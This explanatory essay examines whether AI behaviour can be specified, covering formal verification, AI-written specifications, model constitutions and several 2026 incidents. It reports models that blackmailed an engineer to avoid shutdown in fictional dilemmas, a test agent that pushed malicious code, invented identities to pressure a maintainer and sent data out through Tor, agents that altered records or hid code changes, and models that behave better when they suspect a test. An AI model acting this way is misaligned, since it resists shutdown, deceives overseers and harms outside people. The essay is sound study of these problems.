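Alignment researchers also worried that a clever system could hide something harmful in an answer that passes a gatekeeper's check. Ammann suggested a further proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, the choice among them could convey 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and people could limit the number of bits.

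Verifying answers this way might work for the shortest route between two towns, but hardly for a speech or a business plan. One commenter, who had studied program synthesis, asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers that anyone could verify this way, and how to write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. Another reader proposed assuming that people are safe as long as they receive fewer than N bits from the system, but added that nobody knows a good value for N.

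Ammann had already accepted that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable, because people can talk about anything. She thought the approach suited fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and that securing these would make it harder for people or AI systems to cause a disaster. Hatfield-Dodds found this frustrating because, in his view, advocates talk about narrow, well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. I think this is his most damaging criticism, since it applies even if every proof succeeds.

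### Leaving people out of the specification

A formal-methods researcher who is new to alignment has suggested that some of the gaps between levels can be closed. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* describes a verified garage-door opener that only the owner of a secret key can operate. The program depends on a programming language, which depends on a compiler, and so on down to the hardware. Each layer has its own specification.

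These specifications can disagree. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The proof about the program may assume that it gets a harmless default value, while the proof about the compiler allows anything to happen. Each proof is valid by itself, but engineers discover the disagreement when they try and fail to join them into one proof about the whole system. If the joint proof succeeds, any mistakes in the middle specifications don't affect the final result, so people only need to check the ones at the top and bottom.

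In another essay, the same researcher applied this to human values. A specification that covers many concerns may need a proof about how each pair of them interacts, and 100 concerns make 4,950 pairs. The researcher argued that people are especially unsuited to a specification because they did not evolve to be easy to describe in code. The researcher also doubted that individual humans deserve a special place among the layers of life, and suggested that perhaps the top specification should not mention people at all. An AI system could then build its own model of them and prove that the model is useful for meeting some simpler requirement.

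The simple requirement at the top for a garage door is also what the owner wants, but for an AI system somebody would have to find a simple requirement that does not mention people and is still good for them. If the requirement were to keep the power grid stable, a system with a badly mistaken model of people could satisfy it by cutting off a hospital. The joint proof would still succeed, because the mistake makes no difference to the grid. The researcher accepts that getting the top specification right remains a challenge, which alignment researchers had called the hard part from the beginning.

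### From a paper to a research program

The Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities from 2025, treats the two fields' questions as stages of the same job. It groups research on building safe systems under specification and validation, then design, then verification. Russell and colleagues had already put verification and validity next to each other in 2015.

It is unclear whether anyone can carry out all the stages for an advanced system. Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper was drafted, and turned down an offer of co-authorship. Commenting on Ammann's post, he called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a paper less than a year old, and pointed to projects that the British research agency ARIA and others were funding as tests of the idea.

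Dalrymple was at ARIA when the paper came out. The agency's Safeguarded AI program was already paying researchers to develop a language for writing world models, including models in which nobody knows the right probability.

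## Which of the two premises holds for today's AI systems?

Verification researchers assumed that people can state a requirement worth proving, even if it covers only part of what they want. Alignment researchers assumed that, for a very capable system, stating the right objective is the hard part. Both premises date from before AI systems could write long proofs or follow detailed instructions in English. By late 2026 AI systems could do both, so there is now some evidence on each premise.

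### Proofs for 123 software libraries

On October 22, 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the project was undertaken because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defenses are no longer enough. Verifying the seL4 kernel had taken about 20 person-years, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

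The requirements came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything crashes. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it. In English, each of the 239 properties reads roughly like this:

*Compiled for RISC-V as a single-threaded static binary, and running on the modeled Linux with a fixed amount of memory, this test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

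This is far stronger than a test. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs under 64 MB, and a fuzzer running a million a second would try fewer than 2⁴⁵ of them in a year. But each phrase also leaves something out.

| Phrase | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "this test program" | Parts of the library that the test never calls, or calls in a different order |
| "compiled for RISC-V" | The versions for most phones and laptops, which use other kinds of chip |
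| "single-threaded" | Mistakes that happen when two parts of a program change the same data at once |
| "static binary" | Programs that load the library from a separate file when they start |
| "the modeled Linux" | Anything the real operating system does that the model doesn't allow |
| "a fixed amount of memory" | Machines that give the program a different amount |
| "every input under 64 MB" | Larger files, such as a long video |
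| "exits normally, without a crash…" | Whether the output is right |

The last omission is the biggest. An image library that turned every photo black would satisfy the property, unless the test included an assertion about colors. The researchers could write 239 requirements quickly because hardly anybody wants a library to crash, so they didn't need to say what any of the libraries was for. Researchers who verified neural networks had chosen local robustness for a similar reason.

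Claude also fixed some bugs, and in those cases the proof covers the repaired program, not the one people had been running. Claude found no proof for some of the tests.

### Requirements with more content

Google DeepMind went further in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Pushmeet Kohli, a co-author, had said in 2019 that people can only verify what they can specify. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means roughly that somebody who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to decrypt earlier messages. Cryptographers had defined this property long before any AI system could prove that code has it. It doesn't protect messages still stored on the phone from a thief who can unlock it.

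A person guides the agent that writes the specifications, while the agents that search for proofs work by themselves. The proof agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because the proof checker Lean accepts only valid steps. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, reading those lines would take 260 hours, while reading the proofs would take more than 30 working years.

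Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, which gives them an interest in stressing the part that still needs experts, but the two projects support their conclusion. They also think formalizing code is worthwhile before anyone has a full specification. The head of Anthropic's coding tool had Claude formalize one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Smith similarly observed in 1985 that people find mistakes just by trying to construct a proof.

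In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called generating code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. AI has since made both much easier, at least for ordinary software. The remaining step is the specification, which they wanted humans to write.

Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when a proof took years, readers could presume that nobody had spent them on something trivial, and other researchers reviewed the result and built on it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, to far more than anyone can review in that way. He wants people to stop using that phrase and name the properties they have proved instead. He also expects the approach to work better for some parts of a program than others, just as engineers can say precisely what a car's engine should do but have no formula for a good seat.

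The proofs in both projects are about ordinary programs, namely the libraries and Signal's code, and the requirements concern memory and keys. The verification premise now looks very strong for software like this. But neither project proved anything about the AI models that wrote the proofs, and neither changes the case for the premise when the system is a neural network that talks to people or acts on their behalf.

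### Can AI write the specification too?

If specifications are the bottleneck, one option is to have AI write them from descriptions in English. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a specification can be wrong. It is unsound if it rejects a correct program, and incomplete if it accepts an incorrect one. Suppose a program should list the numbers that two lists have in common, and its specification is "if a number is in the output, it is in both lists". This is sound but incomplete, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this. The paper reports that expert reviewers had labeled a real specification with this kind of fault "strong".

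Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often AI models make such mistakes. They gave three models an English description of a task and a C program meant to do it, and asked for a formal specification to check the program against. The 1,403 programs were human solutions to 500 programming-contest problems. The researchers didn't tell the models that 903 of the programs were faulty, or which ones. A good specification makes the verifier reject a faulty program. The researchers judged each specification by running up to 40 tests and comparing the runs it allowed with the runs that gave the right answer.

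| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Program rejected, but the task misstated | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Program accepted, because the specification follows its mistake | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Program accepted, because the specification is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclear | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 176 | 413 | 390 |

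Each model wrote a correct specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. The true figure may be higher. In a sample of 50 specifications by GPT-5.5, people judged 15 correct, while the automatic method found only 7 and left more unclassified than people did. The models might also have done better with extended reasoning, which Wang and colleagues had switched off.

The most worrying specifications are those that repeat the program's mistake. Suppose a program is meant to add up a list of numbers but skips the last one. A model that reads the program may write the requirement "the result is the sum of all numbers except the last", and the verifier will accept the program. All three models repeated the program's mistake more often than they wrote a specification that was too weak. Specification mining had the same weakness in the 2010s.

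From these numbers we can also estimate how likely a verified program is to be correct when nobody has checked its specification. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, the verifier accepted 14.6% of the correct programs and 9.2% of the faulty ones. If half of all programs are faulty, a program that passes has a 61% chance of being correct (14.6 / (14.6 + 9.2)). With GPT-5.5's specifications, the chance is 87%. Both figures are far lower than people expect when they hear that a program has been proved correct.

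Counting successful proofs can even favor the worse specification. In one of the contest problems, a diamond shape grows by a ring of cells at each step, and a correct program computes its size as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the problem description, it defined the size step by step, as 1 cell, then 4 more, then 8 more. The verifier couldn't prove that this matches the formula, so the attempt counted as a failure, even though the second specification describes the task more fully and would have exposed a wrong formula. Across all three models, 341 of 1,500 attempts on correct programs succeeded from the code alone, compared with 277 when the description was included.

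Wang and colleagues tried to improve the results by having the models work out the requirement first, then revise the specification after each response from the verifier. The share of correct specifications for faulty programs rose from 25% to 29%. The revisions made GPT-5.5's results slightly worse, perhaps because they made its specifications match the faulty programs more closely. A method that reasons about programs in ordinary English, without proofs, was better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

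Smaller checks have had similar results. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), human annotators judged 12 of 20 AI-written specifications incomplete. AI review may not catch such errors. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model judging its own specifications approved 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

Better measurements should help. One method plants small bugs in a correct program and counts how many the specification catches. *Spec-Harness* (2026) measures separately how much a specification requires of a program's input and of its output, and passes the results back to the model so it can revise the weak part. It also notes that earlier tools didn't check whether the model had changed the program to fit the specification. All these methods need correct programs or test cases to compare with, so somebody must already know what the right behavior is.

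### Specifications in ordinary English

Companies that train AI models don't try to state the models' whole purpose in formulas. Anthropic's 84-page constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should act and why. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, but most of it describes values that Claude should weigh against each other. The Model Spec ranks instructions, so that OpenAI's own rules override a developer's and a developer's usually override a user's. Documents like these are near the bottom of the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues drew up for guaranteed safe AI, at level 2, where an opaque AI system interprets ordinary language.

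A formula means the same thing to every verifier, but somebody has to interpret "be honest" or "avoid harm". During training, people or other AI models judge whether an answer fits the document. The trained model then has to apply the document to cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a developer tells a model to discuss only recipes, and a user writes that a dinner guest has stopped breathing. An exception for emergencies settles that case. If the user instead asks how to fry a mushroom from the garden, the developer's rule allows an answer because the question is about a recipe, but the answer could kill somebody if the mushroom is poisonous. The document's writers can add a sentence about mushrooms, but they will not anticipate every such case.

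The programs that Smith criticized in 1985 lacked the common sense to fill such gaps. Today's models have a good deal of it, which undermines part of the original alignment argument. For example, Claude can explain, without a formal definition of "bad", why a system built to cure cancer shouldn't kidnap test subjects.

A model can understand such a document without following it, so Anthropic also studied how to train models on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The direct approach was to train a model on dilemmas much like the test dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

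Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on material that did not resemble the test. In one set of examples, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on these examples cut the model's own misbehavior on the fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the model never faced a dilemma itself in the examples. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well cut misbehavior by more than a factor of three. Versions with better initial training kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice examples work because they teach ethical reasoning, not just the right answers.

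Explaining the reasons for a rule seems to help a model apply it elsewhere, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to specify behavior in prose. But the company that makes the models ran these experiments on older ones, and mostly measured what they did in made-up situations.

### Knowing a rule and following it

In July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real open-source project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking abilities. The models had internet access, and their filters against misuse were switched off. On July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to the project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents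 of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes AISI's report, which counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. In its August statement, reproduced in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AISI called the evidence "a mixed picture". It added that the behavior was possible, sustained and new, which it thought was reason enough to pay attention.

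A missing rule seems an unlikely explanation, since a rule against planting malicious code in other people's software is easy to write in English. If the model had been shown the plan beforehand and had called it harmful, that would show that it could make the right judgment, but not that it would act on it during a hacking exercise. A developer therefore can't establish what a model will do just by asking it questions about its constitution. A model that gave the right answer and attacked anyway would be the kind that Christiano worried about in 2019. Missing rules don't easily explain some other failures from 2026 either. Anthropic researchers found that some agents in simulated workplaces altered records or hid a change they had made to code, and a developer could write rules against both without a theory of human values.

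Even if the model answered a question about harm correctly, that would not show what it "knew" while it was attacking. Such a question directs attention to ethics in a way that a hacking puzzle does not, and a person might also answer differently in the two settings. The model may also have thought the project was part of a fictional test, and so may not have expected to harm anybody. Because the filters were off, the incident is also weak evidence of how often the public version would do such things.

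The attack alone doesn't identify its cause. If training rewarded the model for every hacking exercise it solved and didn't penalize harm to outsiders, then the reward favored the attack and the fault lies in the objective, as alignment researchers had warned. If training did penalize such attacks and the model learned to make them anyway, the cause is inner misalignment. Both explanations fit the evidence. A well-written constitution doesn't settle the question, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and somebody has to turn the prose into scores.

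So the alignment premise should be split into two parts. Describing to a machine what people want has become much easier than Soares and Fallenstein expected in 2014. Making the machine act on that description now looks like the harder problem, and an unknown part of that problem is still one of specification.

### Is a complete specification impossible?

Some arguments would strengthen the alignment premise by ruling out any complete specification of harm or human values. One is based on counting rules. Ten yes/no facts about a situation give 1,024 situations, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for which of them count as harmful. Texts of 100 bits can specify at most 2¹⁰⁰ of those rules. The shortest description of almost every rule is therefore about as long as a list of all 1,024 verdicts. With 100 facts, that list would be too long for any computer.

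The counting is correct, but it applies to a rule picked at random. People's judgments about harm must follow patterns, because children learn them from a limited number of examples. Human values could be among the rare rules with a manageable description. Language models offer some support for this, since they learned to predict many of these judgments from a finite amount of text.

Another argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do a particular thing, such as send out a password. The theorem assumes that the verifier has to give an answer every time. In practice, a verifier can reject whatever it can't settle, and engineers can write programs that are easier to check. The theorem is also about checking whether a program meets a requirement, so it gives no reason to think that people can't write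 the requirement.

An argument from disagreement seems better. People disagree about what is harmful and change their minds over the decades, so any fixed specification will eventually be wrong by somebody's standards. But this mostly shows that people should keep the ability to revise the specification. The argument is a proof of disaster only if a system acts irreversibly on the first version, the condition Wiener attached to his 1960 warning.

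### Is misalignment just a bug?

The opposite view is that many cases of misalignment are ordinary bugs, which developers can fix by improving the specification. The boat that circled in a harbor fits this view well, since a reward for finishing the race would have removed the reason to circle. *Teaching Claude Why* also somewhat supports this view, because models behaved better after training on a fuller account of how they should behave and why.

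Fixing a bug this way requires noticing it, tracing it to the specification, and finding a repair that works beyond the case that revealed it. Training on blackmail dilemmas fell short on the third step, because it nearly eliminated the behavior in the test but more of it remained in other settings. The second step is the problem in AISI's incident, because nobody has established that the specification was missing a sentence.

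Bad behavior can also be hard to notice if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the cases it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it goes from suspecting a test in 10% of cases to suspecting one in 90%, the measured attack rate falls from 18% to 2%, although the model is as dangerous as before when it believes a situation is real.
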